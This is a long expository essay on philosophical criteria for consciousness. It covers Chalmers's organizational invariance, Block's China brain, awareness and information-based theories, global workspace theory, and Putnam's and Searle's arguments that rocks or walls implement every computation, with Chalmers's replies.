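An "if and only if" criterion can include too much or too little. The first mistake, "liberalism", is to ascribe mental properties to things that don't have them. The second, "chauvinism", is to deny mental properties to things that do. Functionalists had accused behaviourists, who explain mental states as dispositions to behave, of liberalism. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, an extract from his article *Troubles with Functionalism*, argues that functionalists make the same mistake.

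Correcting one mistake can lead to the other. A functionalist could avoid liberalism by requiring a system to work the way true human psychology describes. But if we met Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours, this stricter theory would imply that they had no mental states merely because they are not like us.

The university course notes *Functionalism and qualia* explain that functionalists face both dangers because they must supply, for each mental property, a role such that something has the property if and only if one of its states plays that role. Chalmers's principle states only a sufficient condition. It does not imply that anything lacks consciousness merely because it differs from us, so it cannot be chauvinist, but it would be too liberal if some isomorph of a conscious system had no experience.

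Block's most famous example is of this kind. Each person in China does the job of one neuron, radio links replace synapses, and the network controls a body. This might take a hundred times as many people as China has, but that is only a practical difficulty. Many readers feel sure that the network as a whole would experience nothing, even though the people in it would.

Chalmers accepts that the network of people would be conscious. He suggests that if it were sped up a million times and shrunk to the size of a head, it would look a lot like a brain, with tiny people in place of neurons. He also applies the Fading Qualia argument, imagining that engineers spread the chips of his silicon isomorph over many square miles, slow them down until people could keep up, and then replace them with people one by one. Since the organization stays the same, any fading of experience would again produce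 someone like Joe.

Chalmers concedes to Block that we know neurons can support experience and do not know this about people with radios. His case that a population of such people could be conscious is therefore no stronger than the Fading Qualia argument. A critic could rule out the population by stipulating that no conscious system has conscious parts. But then a woman would lose consciousness as soon as a tiny conscious being took over the job of one of her neurons. Chalmers would not expect this replacement to transform her experience, and it is hard to see why it should.

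The population of China is therefore a poor test for a criterion based on Chalmers's principle. Anyone who accepts the principle has to count an isomorphic population as conscious, however strange that seems. A useful test case must raise some objection besides strangeness.

People face a similar choice between too much and too little when they ask which changes would preserve consciousness. On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed copies whose small parts had the same causal roles as those of the originals. He said it would be sufficient for him to stop worrying about whether a copy was conscious if someone had verified this match and the copy also behaved like the original. He stressed that he had said "sufficient" and not "necessary".

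In *Defining causal isomorphism*, the forum user badtheatre (2013) asked for a condition that was both necessary and sufficient. If program A contains a consciousness, the post asked, what would we have to prove about program B to conclude that it contains one too? Requiring the two programs to match point by point seemed too strict, but allowing any reversible translation between their states seemed too lax, because a running program would then match a machine that only stored the program's starting state and counted upwards.

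In the discussion of *Defining causal isomorphism*, badtheatre said the question came from a thought experiment about cellular automata. These are rows or grids of cells that repeatedly change according to a simple rule, and some can run any computer program, though perhaps very slowly. badtheatre felt strongly that if one of them ran a program containing a conscious mind, the mind would still be conscious. Yet the cells need not correspond one to one with the parts of the original program. Another user asked what "the same structure" would mean even for simple programs, such as one that prints the first ten numbers and one that speaks them. The participants did not agree on a definition.

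### Requirements and test cases

Chalmers wants the final laws of consciousness to be precise enough that, together with the physical facts about a system, they would let us predict all the facts about its experience. A criterion that only sorted conscious systems from unconscious ones would be less ambitious, but it would still have to meet several requirements:

- We could apply it to a physical description of a system without knowing beforehand whether the system was conscious.
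- It would give an answer for every system, or else tell us which cases are borderline.
- It would give functional isomorphs the same answer, as the principle requires.
- It would identify what conscious organizations have in common, and not merely list them.

It is hard to find a simple feature that all isomorphs must share. Chalmers remarks that most simple features are not organizational invariants. Mass, for example, is simple, but a chip can differ in mass from the neuron it replaces. He adds that most organizational invariants are not simple. The ability to play chess can survive a change of material, but nobody expects it to appear in a basic law of nature. Someone who only wants to tell which systems are conscious could accept a more complicated feature than someone looking for a fundamental law.

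A criterion also has to give believable results for particular systems. The table shows how three deliberately crude criteria would classify seven test cases.

| System | Desired answer: conscious? | "It is an isomorph of Chalmers" | "It contains neurons" | "It can hold a conversation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult with a differently wired brain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dog | Yes | No | Yes | No |
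| A computer simulation of a stranger's brain | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A rock | No | No | No | No |
| A clock | No | No | No | No |
| A recording of a brain's past activity | No | No | No | No |
| A lookup table with a reply for every possible conversation | Probably not | No | No | Yes |

The isomorph criterion is chauvinist, since it excludes everyone except Chalmers. The conversation criterion excludes the dog and includes the lookup table. The neuron criterion does best, misclassifying only the simulated brain, although it would also include a few neurons in a dish. The rock and the clock are not isomorphs of a brain under an ordinary understanding of "same organization", but some philosophers argue that a sufficiently clever mapping would make them so.

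The desired answers are judgments rather than measurements, and some are more secure than others. Few people doubt that other adults are conscious, and the case for dogs is also good. In Chalmers's example, a dog takes in information about a fire hydrant and uses it to control its behaviour. He thinks the dog probably experiences the hydrant in a way somewhat like human vision, and he tentatively extends this reasoning to flies.

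Whether a criterion should count a simulated brain as conscious depends on Chalmers's principle and on whether the computer running the simulation has the brain's organization. He argues that it does, because in a neuron-by-neuron simulation a memory location represents each neuron, and the voltages in the circuits affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. If he is right, the principle applies to the computer. A reader who rejects the principle, or who denies that the computer has the right organization, will not want a criterion to include the simulation.

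Chalmers takes seriously the idea that very simple systems have very simple experiences, so the answers about the rock and the clock need a qualification. He suggests that a rock may contain conscious systems, though he would not quite call the rock itself conscious. Someone who shares this view can still deny that any rock has the experience of watching a basketball game. A criterion loose enough to attribute that experience to a rock would probably attribute everyone else's experiences to it too, and would then no longer distinguish one mind from another.

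The recording passes through states that match those of a brain on one occasion, but it would carry on in the same way if someone asked it a new question. Most people would not think that replaying it creates a new episode of experience. The lookup table is harder to judge, because it can answer any question as well as a person but does so by retrieving a stored reply. Chalmers denies that his replacement arguments extend to it, since it would not form the judgements that a person forms. It might still have some other kind of experience, so a criterion that counts the table as conscious is less plausible for doing so, but not refuted.

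## Do Chalmers's other proposed laws supply the missing condition?

Chalmers proposes two other laws besides organizational invariance. The principle of structural coherence connects consciousness with information that can guide behaviour, and the double-aspect theory connects it with information in a much weaker sense. Organizational invariance is useful only if we already know of one conscious system. But these two proposals describe physical features we could look for in any system, so either might supply the missing condition.

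### Awareness and the two-way match

Chalmers uses "awareness" as a technical term for the functional counterpart of experience. He defines it as *direct availability for global control*, which means that information is ready to guide a wide range of behaviour. He first counts a person as aware of information if she can access it and use it in speech and deliberate action. He then requires the access to be direct, because a woman may know that her bicycle is downstairs while thinking about something else, and this knowledge gives her no experience until she calls it to mind. He also drops the requirement of speech, because other mammals probably have experiences but cannot report anything.

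According to the principle of structural coherence, consciousness and awareness always occur together, and their structures mirror each other. Someone who sees a red book on a table can point to its corners, pick it up and describe it, so her brain must hold the details she sees in a usable form. The colours people experience vary along three dimensions, and as *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* points out, the visual system also analyses light along three axes. Similarly, a more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing.

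Even a perfect match would leave out part of experience, since colours could conceivably be inverted without changing the relations among them. With enough knowledge of a bat's brain, we could work out which sounds it experiences as similar, but not how any of them feels to the bat. The principle could still settle whether the bat is conscious.

The match would fail if information could be available without experience, or the other way round. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separates phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access-consciousness, whose mark is availability for reasoning and for guiding speech and action rationally. Chalmers discusses several cases in which the two seem to come apart:

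- A woman suddenly notices that a drill has been running for some time. Block suggests that she experienced the noise all along without having access to it. Chalmers replies that the information was available throughout and she had simply not used it.
- An experimenter briefly flashes nine letters in three rows. People can name the letters in whichever row the experimenter asks for, but then cannot name the others. Block thinks they experience all nine letters and have access to three. Chalmers thinks all nine were available at first, and that reading out one row destroyed access to the rest.
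- People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet if an experimenter makes them guess whether a light there is red or green, they are usually right. Chalmers answers that this information guides very little behaviour without prompting, so it is not available for *global* control.

These replies are reasonable, but they show how flexible the word "available" is. In *Availability*, a response to Block, Chalmers welcomes counterexamples because they help refine the definition. He hopes to find a property that matches experience perfectly, at least in familiar cases. But a definition adjusted to fit adult humans may be wrong about very different systems, which a full criterion must also cover.

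### Awareness as a criterion

If the match is a universal law, it yields this condition:

*A system is conscious of some information if and only if that information is directly available to it for global control.*

Chalmers argues separately that awareness is necessary for consciousness and that it is sufficient. He thinks it is necessary because every experience he knows of comes with awareness, and the simplest assumption is that all others do too. But any experience a person can report is available to guide her speech, and therefore comes with awareness. If an electron had a rich conscious life, nobody could find out. Every experience we knew about would come with awareness even if experience without it were common. The known cases are therefore weak evidence, and the argument depends almost entirely on simplicity.

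To show that awareness is sufficient for experience, Chalmers considers whether some further ingredient, which he calls the X-factor, is also needed. He cannot use his own case to rule out any property he has always had. For example, awareness might produce experience only in Australians, or only within a hundred million miles of a star. We dismiss these suggestions because they complicate the law for no reason. He thinks requiring living cells is just as arbitrary, like exempting gold objects from Newton's third law.

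The comparison is unfair to the biological view. Physicists can test whether gold obeys Newton's laws, but nobody has independently confirmed experience in anything without living cells. Neurons also carry out the relevant functions in every case we know of, whereas being Australian plays no part in them. Chalmers calls the argument somewhat tentative. His neuron-replacement arguments cannot make up for its weakness, because they keep the organization fixed, and two systems can both have awareness while differing greatly in organization. The claim that awareness is sufficient for consciousness therefore goes well beyond organizational invariance.

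The criterion gives believable answers about many systems. Dogs and mice pass, since what they perceive guides many kinds of behaviour. A simulated brain passes if the computer running it really has the brain's organization, because awareness is a functional property. The simulation's lack of a body need not count against it, since it would be in a similar position to a person who is dreaming. Chalmers suggests that when people dream, information reaches the place from which it would normally guide action, although the systems that control action are mostly shut down.

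Simple control systems are harder to classify. A thermostat's temperature reading controls everything it does, so the thermostat is aware of the temperature if "global" means "affecting all of a system's behaviour". It is not aware if "global" means "affecting a wide range of behaviour", because it can only switch the heating and cooling. Chalmers thinks we might suppose that information was unconscious if an animal could use it only in a single minor reaction, but he doesn't say how many reactions it would have to affect to be conscious. He concedes that "awareness" has a clear meaning only for systems roughly as complex as humans, and that for much simpler ones it is too indeterminate to explain anything.

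Whether control is global also depends on what we count as the system. A signal might govern everything in one small region of the brain but hardly affect the person. Its control would then be global in the region but not in the person, and the criterion does not determine which of them to consider.

Chalmers takes this vagueness as a reason to deny that structural coherence is a fundamental law, and he allows that it may have exceptions. But he expects any correct theory to imply something close to it, so he looks for a simpler physical feature from which structural coherence and organizational invariance might both follow.

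### Information as a difference that makes a difference

He proposes information as the feature, roughly in the sense of the mathematician Claude Shannon. Information in this sense is the selection of one state from a range of possible states, and it doesn't have to be about anything, as information in the everyday sense does. Chalmers defines an information space as a set of abstract states together with the differences among them. The simplest useful example has two states, 0 and 1, which have no features except that they differ. A space of ten-digit binary strings has 1,024 states, each with a structure of its own.

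A physical object realizes an information space through its effects. Chalmers borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is "a difference that makes a difference". A light switch can be in infinitely many positions, but the light is either on or off. If the light goes off once the switch is about a third of the way down, all positions above that point count as one information state and all positions below it as another.

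Chalmers defines information states informally, but the basic idea can be expressed mathematically. For a given causal pathway, such as the one from the switch to the light, let f(p) be the effect at the end of the pathway when the object is in physical state p. Then p and q realize the same information state exactly when f(p) = f(q). The information space therefore depends on both the object and the chosen pathway.

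Experiences also form information spaces, since they resemble and differ from one another in systematic ways. When someone sees a colour, her experience has a position in a three-dimensional space of possible colours, and a state of her visual system has the corresponding position. Chalmers suggests that the experience and the visual state are two aspects of the same information. According to his double-aspect principle, every experience realizes an information state that the brain also realizes physically. Conversely, in *at least some* physically realized information spaces, every state that occurs physically also occurs as an experience. To give a sufficient condition, the principle would have to specify which spaces these are.

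The proposal fits organizational invariance, because functional isomorphs contain the same differences with the same effects. Chalmers reached it by asking why a brain would judge that it has experiences. When someone sees red, the later stages of processing have no access to the wavelength of the light or to the firing of neurons in the visual cortex. They receive only the colour's position among the possible colours. If such a system were asked how red differs from green, it could answer only that the two are different in quality. Chalmers reasons that if information explains what people say about their experience, it may also be the basis of the experience. But this explanation requires information to reach processes that form judgements, so it supports a link between experience and information that reaches those processes at least as well as a link between experience and information in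 general.

### What it might be like to be a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating below 18 degrees, turns on the cooling above 24 and does nothing in between. Its sensor is in a slightly different physical state at every temperature, but the thermostat responds in only three ways. For example, it heats at both 10 and 15 degrees but does nothing at 20. The thermostat therefore realizes an information space with three states.

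If all information has an experiential aspect, the thermostat's three states come with three experiences. Chalmers compares them to seeing nothing but black, nothing but white or nothing but grey, but says this comparison makes them seem too rich. The experiences would differ from one another but have no further structure. At most, the thermostat would have something like a bare flash of experience. Chalmers does not suggest that it thinks or has any sense of itself.

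Chalmers starts with humans and moves through mice, fish and slugs to simple neural networks. Each system can make fewer distinctions than the one before, so its experience is presumably simpler too. If experience disappeared before perception did, either it would vanish suddenly or some animals would have far poorer experiences than their perceptual abilities suggest. Any exact cut-off would seem arbitrary. He also thinks that if experience is a fundamental property, it would be odd for it to appear only late in the universe's history and only in a few complex systems.

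Many people feel that a thermostat cannot have experiences because we understand everything it does. Chalmers replies that a complete account of the brain's workings would not mention experience either. This answers one objection to conscious thermostats but is not evidence that thermostats are conscious. His argument from gradual simplification depends on his view that consciousness has no borderline cases, which Mogensen rejects. Someone who does not think experience is fundamental will also see no reason to expect it everywhere.

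### Experience everywhere, or a restriction

Chalmers could accept that every physically realized information space comes with experience. He would then have a necessary and sufficient condition, but everything would meet it. There is information wherever there is cause and effect, so experience would be associated even with rocks and electrons. This would also undermine his case that awareness is necessary for consciousness, unless he counted electrons as aware.

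Benjamin Libet, Valerie Hardcastle and Max Velmans objected that much of the information in a brain is not conscious. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his 1997 reply to critics, Chalmers answers that such information might belong to a consciousness other than the person's own. A single neuron, for example, might have experiences that the person knows nothing about. A further condition would then be needed to determine which information in the brain belongs to the person's consciousness. In his book, Chalmers lists this as an open question and supposes that direct availability for global control is relevant, but this is the same notion that was too vague before.

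There might also be far too many subjects. The wire from the thermostat to the heater turns the heater on or off, so relative to this pathway the thermostat has two information states. Relative to heating and cooling together, it has three. It is unclear whether the thermostat would have two possible experiences, three, or one set of two and another of three. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat has a standard information space because we single it out as an information processor, but a law of nature should not depend on how people classify things. A brain has many more pathways to choose from, so it might contain many subjects with almost the same experiences. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than experience in a thermostat.

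The alternative is to restrict the principle to certain kinds of information. Chalmers considers requiring that information be amplified, so that it comes to have large effects. He notes that plenty of amplified information does not seem conscious, and that he cannot say exactly what amplification is. He also considers counting only "active" or "natural" causal relations, but does not define these either. He suspects that some restriction is correct and that thermostats might satisfy it anyway. Another possible restriction is based on integrated information theory's measure of causal unity.

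*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* describes the double-aspect theory of information as "more of an idea than a theory", but predicts that structural coherence and organizational invariance will be part of any satisfactory account. In 1997 Chalmers repeated that the double-aspect theory was more likely than not to be wrong. He still favoured it because the most striking matches he could find between experience and the brain were in information. He left open whether experience is everywhere, and suggested that several simple laws might combine to produce it only in certain complex systems.

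### Could a global workspace be the restriction?

Global workspace theory offers a more concrete way to select the relevant information. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in a 1988 book, which *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* summarizes. In this theory, the mind contains many specialized processors that work unconsciously. A processor can share a result with all the others by sending it to a central workspace, which works like a blackboard. If a processor that recognizes faces sends "this is Anna" to the workspace, the processors for speech, memory and movement can all use it.

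One possible criterion based on this idea is that a system is conscious of exactly the information in its global workspace. A thermostat would fail because it has no set of specialized processors that could share information. A dog would pass if its brain has a workspace, and so would a simulated brain that reproduced one. This criterion is more definite than a requirement of "global control", but it doesn't specify how many processors a system needs or how widely they must share information.

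In *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject* (2005), Shanahan provisionally endorses the theory's central claims and recommends them as a possible basis for a science of consciousness. He also argues that the theory alone does not fully account for the conscious subject.

How much global workspace theory adds to Chalmers's awareness criterion depends on what counts as a workspace. If the word covers any arrangement that makes information widely available, the theory is almost the same as that criterion and just as vague. Baars makes the stronger proposal that the workspace is a single unified system. Chalmers points out that this could be false even of humans, since different mechanisms might make information available at different times. As a universal condition for consciousness, it would risk chauvinism, because it would deny experience to any creature that made information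 widely available in another way.

Experiments on humans cannot easily settle which version is right. Researchers identify what is conscious mainly by asking people, so they find the mechanisms that make information available for report. Chalmers makes this point about rhythmic firing in the cortex at around 40 cycles per second, which Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed as the neural basis of consciousness. Even if that rhythm makes information available in humans, we have no reason to expect the same rhythm in a test tube to produce experiences like ours. Similarly, finding a workspace in humans could not show that an animal that lacks one, but uses information just as flexibly, has no experience. Baars suggested to Chalmers in conversation that psychologists could treat the link between the workspace and experience as a brute fact. Chalmers agrees that research can proceed on that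 basis, but points out that it adds a basic principle to the theory.

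## Can a rock or a clock share the organization of a brain?

Every proposal so far depends on there being a fact about which organization a physical system has. But an organization is an abstract pattern, and to find it in a piece of matter we have to choose which physical states correspond to the states of the pattern. If any pairing is allowed, a rock might have the organization of every brain at once. The principle of organizational invariance would then imply that the rock has everybody's experiences.

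Chalmers treats this as a problem about computation, because he regards a computation as an abstract specification of causal organization. A physical system *implements* a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure under a mapping, which is a rule that assigns physical states to formal ones. With a good definition of implementation, we could therefore also determine when a rock, a computer and a brain share an organization.

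### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. A system is open if its surroundings act on it, as they do on almost everything. A finite-state automaton (FSA) is an abstract machine with a list of states, which have no parts, and a table that gives the state that follows each one. The drum with eight positions from the beginning of this report works this way.

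Putnam's example is an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps it goes through the sequence ABABABA. He then takes any object, such as a rock, and any period, such as 12:00 to 12:07.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because signals from natural clocks in its surroundings keep changing it slightly.
2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s1 be the set of all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. Since the rock never repeats itself, these sets do not overlap.
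3. Define physical state *a* as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and physical state *b* as being in s2, s4 or s6.
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through *abababa*, as the automaton requires.

The recipe works for any other automaton without inputs. If the automaton went through the states ABCABCA, we would map s1, s4 and s7 to A, s2 and s5 to B, and s3 and s6 to C. With a longer list of shorter stages, we could do the same for an automaton that described a brain.

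Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he grants that a computer could simulate the brain, just as it could simulate the weather, but argues that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it. Under the right interpretation, he says, his wall is running the word processor Wordstar. A wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so some pattern in their motion would almost certainly match the program. Sprevak points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012) that a sceptic could ask Searle to produce the pattern. Putnam's argument is stronger because Putnam shows how to construct one.

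Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind, and critics of machine consciousness still use his argument. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that if computational structure alone determined consciousness, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy could all be conscious, because each can implement any computation over a finite period under a suitable interpretation.

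Many people first object that *a* and *b* are only arbitrary collections, not real states of the rock. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) does not rely on this objection, because he knows of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Sprevak adds that accepted physical states are often collections of this kind too. For example, different electrical signals in different components can put a desktop computer in the same computational state.

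### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock only happens to go through the right sequence of states. Implementation requires *strong conditionals*, which concern what a system would do and not only what it does. If the automaton goes from A to B, the rock would have to go from *a* to *b* however it came to be in *a*. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the idea with multiplication. A device that we can match to 3 × 3 = 9 on one run multiplies only if it would also have given the right product for other numbers.

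The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, its transitions are unreliable. Putnam defined *b* using the states the rock actually passed through, but if slightly more light had fallen on the rock at 12:01, it would have entered a different state that nobody had mapped to anything. Putnam anticipated this objection and argued that a perfect mathematician could work out the next stage from the rock's state and the influences on it. But the mathematician would also have to know the influences during the next minute. Chalmers considers this cheating, since the present state is supposed to bring about the next one without help from those later influences.

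Putnam's construction also fails to account for states that the system never enters. Suppose an automaton has five states. A and B lead to each other, while C leads to D, D to E and E back to C. If the automaton starts in A, it will never reach C, and the construction doesn't specify which physical states of the rock would count as C. An implementation has to match the automaton's whole transition table, but the rock matches only one *trace*, the record of a single run.

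Putnam also objected that claims about what would have happened are vague, because they depend on which imaginary situations we consider most similar to the real one. Chalmers answers that his conditionals do not depend on similarity. They work like the law of gravity, which covers any two bodies with mass in any circumstances and would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

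Under strong conditionals, whether a system implements a computation depends partly on what it would do in situations that never arise. Chalmers mentions in a footnote Tim Maudlin's doubt that what never happens could make any difference to conscious experience, and says the doubt needs separate discussion.

### A clock and a dial

In his 1993 paper, Chalmers had thought that reliable transitions did all the work in excluding Searle's wall. Three years later he proved that they exclude very little, at least for automata without inputs. A system needs only two simple parts to satisfy all the strong conditionals:

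- a *clock*, which reliably goes through a sequence of states without repeating any, whatever happens around it;
- a *dial*, which can be in many different states and stays in whichever one it is put.

The five-state automaton shows how the proof works. Each physical state of the system combines a clock reading with a dial setting, and we map these combinations to the automaton's states.

| Clock reading | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
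|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | E |
| 4 | B | C |
| 5 | A | D |

If the dial is at 1, the system goes through A, B, A, B and A. Unlike the rock, it does so reliably, because nothing disturbs the clock. It also has physical states for C, D and E, even though it never enters them. If the dial had been at 2 and the clock at 4, the system would have been in C and would then have moved to D. The same is true wherever C occurs in the table, so the transition from C to D is fully lawful. An automaton with more separate sequences needs more dial settings, and one with longer sequences needs more clock readings. The only remaining problem is that the last reading has no successor, which Chalmers avoids by supposing that the clock never runs out.

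An ordinary object can have both a clock and a dial. A calendar clock with an alarm setting does, and Chalmers suggests that radioactive decay might serve as the clock in most objects, and the marks on a rock as its dial. Putnam's conclusion therefore holds with a small amendment: every system that contains a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton (FSA) without inputs.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong things to compare with minds. Each state can lead to only one other, so their structure consists of unbranching sequences that end in loops. A wind-up toy that copied a person's movements for a lifetime could not have acted differently if the world had treated it differently, as the person could, and he thinks it would not be a cognitive system at all.

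Someone might object that a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed has a mind without any inputs or outputs. Chalmers replies that we only have to draw the boundary of the system further in. The rest of the brain would still respond in complex ways if something stimulated the optic nerve or visual cortex, so it is sensitive to inputs even when it isn't getting them.

### A prime tester that never tests anything

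When an automaton has inputs, its table must give the next state for each combination of state and input. A clock is no longer enough to implement it, because a clock carries on in the same way whatever the input. Putnam accepted that a rock could not implement an automaton with arbitrary inputs and outputs, since it doesn't have the right inputs and outputs. He argued for the weaker claim that any system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that pattern. If so, nothing inside the system would matter, and functionalism would amount to behaviourism.

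Putnam's own argument for this fails, as before, because he considers only the inputs that actually arrive. Chalmers again repairs it. He adds an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a strip of paper that receives a new mark for each input.

Two machines can behave identically even though only one of them does any arithmetic. The zero machine outputs 0 at every step, whatever its input. The prime tester checks whether its input is a prime number by looking for divisors, but it also outputs 0 at every step, whatever it finds.

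Suppose we add a strip of paper and a dial to the zero machine, then feed in the number 91 and nothing after it. The strip reads "91", then "91, blank", then "91, blank, blank", and so on. We map the first of these to the prime tester's state when it has just received 91, the second to its state when it is trying to divide 91 by 2, and the third to its state when it is trying 3. If the number had been 89, the strip would have had different marks, which we map to the prime tester's states for 89. Every sequence of inputs produces its own physical state, so no physical state has to stand for two stages of the calculation. The dial's settings cover any states that the prime tester could start in but would not otherwise reach. All the strong conditionals hold, so by this definition the zero machine with its strip of paper and dial implements the prime tester.

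The machine only keeps a list, so whoever writes out the mapping has to do all the dividing. Chalmers finds the result very counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind. It would also mean that two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera that recorded what happened to them.

Chalmers reaches a similar result without the dial and the recorder. A theorem about FSAs implies that any two FSAs whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way both implement a simpler FSA with that same input-output behaviour. For the zero machine and the prime tester, this simpler automaton has one state and always outputs 0. Suppose that, if a simpler automaton is enough to produce a mind's behaviour, any further structure is irrelevant. Two minds that behaved alike would then owe their mental properties to the same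 simple automaton. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to reject either that supposition or the use of FSAs to describe minds, and Chalmers rejects the use of FSAs.

### States with parts

An FSA's states have no internal parts, whereas a brain's state consists of the states of billions of interacting neurons. To capture this structure, Chalmers introduces the *combinatorial-state automaton*, or CSA, whose state is a list of components [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. The components, their possible values and the rules that update them correspond to the three things that specify a functional organization.

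Chalmers changes his definition of implementation to match. A physical system implements a CSA if we can divide it into parts, one for each component, and map the states of each part to the values of its component so that the strong conditionals hold for every rule. For *every* combination of values and inputs, being in the corresponding physical condition would cause the system to enter a condition that maps to the right next values and to give the right output. The parts must be independent of one another, which Chalmers ensures by requiring them to occupy separate regions of space.

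The toy network is a CSA with three components, A, B and C. The input or C turns A on, A turns B on, and B turns C on unless A is on. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the circulating pulse takes the network from [1,0,0] to [0,1,0] to [0,0,1] and back to [1,0,0].

Writing states as lists does not by itself prevent a clock and a dial from implementing the automaton. Sprevak shows this by encoding each list as a single number. He counts off as 1 and on as 2, and uses these values as powers of the primes 2, 3 and 5. The state [1,0,0] (on, off, off) becomes 2² × 3 × 5, which is 60, and the next two states become 90 and 150. An FSA that goes from 60 to 90 to 150 and back carries the same information as the lists, and a clock and a dial can implement it. The only protection against this is the requirement that each component of the list have its own physical part.

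To see how this demand helps, suppose someone tries to find the toy network in three separate clocks that tick together. We map clock A's readings 1, 4, 7 and so on to 1, and its other readings to 0. We do the same for the other two clocks, but the readings mapped to 1 are 2, 5, 8 and so on for clock B, and 3, 6, 9 and so on for clock C. As the clocks run, they go through [1,0,0], [0,1,0] and [0,0,1], like the network.

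But the strong conditionals also cover the case in which clocks A and B are at reading 2 while clock C is at reading 1. This combination maps to [0,1,0], so C ought to be on at the next step. But clock C moves to reading 2, which we have mapped to 0. We can't correct this by mapping reading 2 to 1, because clock C also moves to reading 2 from [1,0,0], and there C ought to be off at the next step. No mapping will work, because C's next state has to depend on A and B, and clock C runs independently of the other two clocks.

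Input memories in the three regions would fail for the same reason if each recorded only its own past and the inputs. Chalmers therefore thinks that very few physical systems implement any given complex CSA. This also answers Searle's claim that computation is relative to an observer. A single machine implements many computations at once, and an observer can choose which to describe but not which it implements. Looking at the three clocks differently wouldn't turn them into the network.

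In 1993 Chalmers had supported this with a calculation. A CSA with a thousand components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each state constrains what must follow. The chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy all of these constraints is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This gives weaker support than it seems to, because an FSA with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states also imposes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ constraints, and a clock with a dial satisfies all of them if it runs long enough. This is possible because we choose the mapping after seeing how the clock behaves. The three clocks fail because they don't affect one another, not because of the low probability.

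### The machine that triples

Even a machine whose parts affect one another can count as implementing a CSA without following any of the CSA's rules. In an example Chalmers found, each part copies the full contents of all the parts, along with any input, at every step.

Suppose we want to imitate the toy network, starting from [1,0,0] with no input. Each of the three regions starts by holding one digit. After that, all three regions always have the same contents, but we interpret those contents differently in each region.

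| Step | Each region contains | Digits per region | We map regions A, B, C to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in A, 0 in B, 0 in C | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 100100100 | 9 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | the previous contents three times over | 27 | 1, 0, 0 |

In region B, for example, "100" means that A was on one step earlier, so we map it to 1. In region C the same string means that B was off, so we map it to 0.

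This machine passes the test that the three clocks failed. If someone had changed the contents of region A at step 1, all three regions would have contained a different string at step 2, and we could have mapped that string to whatever values the rules require. These mappings never conflict, because no two histories produce the same string. The strong conditionals therefore hold for every combination, including those that never occur. Yet the machine only copies, and we could use exactly the same copying to imitate a completely different three-component network instead of the toy network by changing only the mapping.

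The contents of such a machine triple at every step, so after 100 steps each region holds 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as much as at the start. Chalmers shows that any blind imitation of this kind with *n* components grows by a factor of *n* at each step. For a brain with a hundred billion neurons, eight steps would increase its size by a factor of 10⁸⁸, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each step corresponded to a thousandth of a second, the imitation would need more atoms than that to cover less than a hundredth of a second of the brain's activity.

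The estimate assumes that storing twice as much detail takes twice as much space, so it would not apply to a part that could store unlimited detail in a fixed space. In 1993 Chalmers conceded that nobody could rule out an infinitely rich structure inside every proton, but he thought anyone who relied on this possibility would need a remarkably strong argument.

Chalmers is therefore confident that no real rock implements the CSA of a brain. But the copying machine is logically possible, and he does not think it should count as an implementation, because it seems to lack the right structure however large it gets. One could instead accept it as an implementation because something so enormous contains every computation, as Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every book.

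How much this matters for consciousness depends on how strongly organization is linked to experience. If organization logically guaranteed experience, every possible copying machine would have to have a mind. Chalmers defends the link only as a law of nature, which need not apply to physically impossible machines. Still, a definition that correctly rules out copying machines only because the universe is too small to hold them doesn't identify what a brain and its simulation share and the copying machines lack. A criterion has to identify that to explain what makes a system conscious.

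Chalmers suggests two repairs but develops neither. One is a *uniformity* clause, which would require the same causal mechanism to underlie every instance of a given transition. In the relay version of the toy network, B always comes on because A's contacts power its magnet. In the copying machine, B "comes on" whenever region B acquires one of endlessly many strings that have nothing in common except that we map them all to the same state. Ma and Kanai likewise hold that consciousness requires more than a formal mapping onto a table of transitions. But it is hard to say how uniform a mechanism must be. Ordinary computers sometimes move data from one circuit to another during a calculation, so a strict clause might exclude them too.

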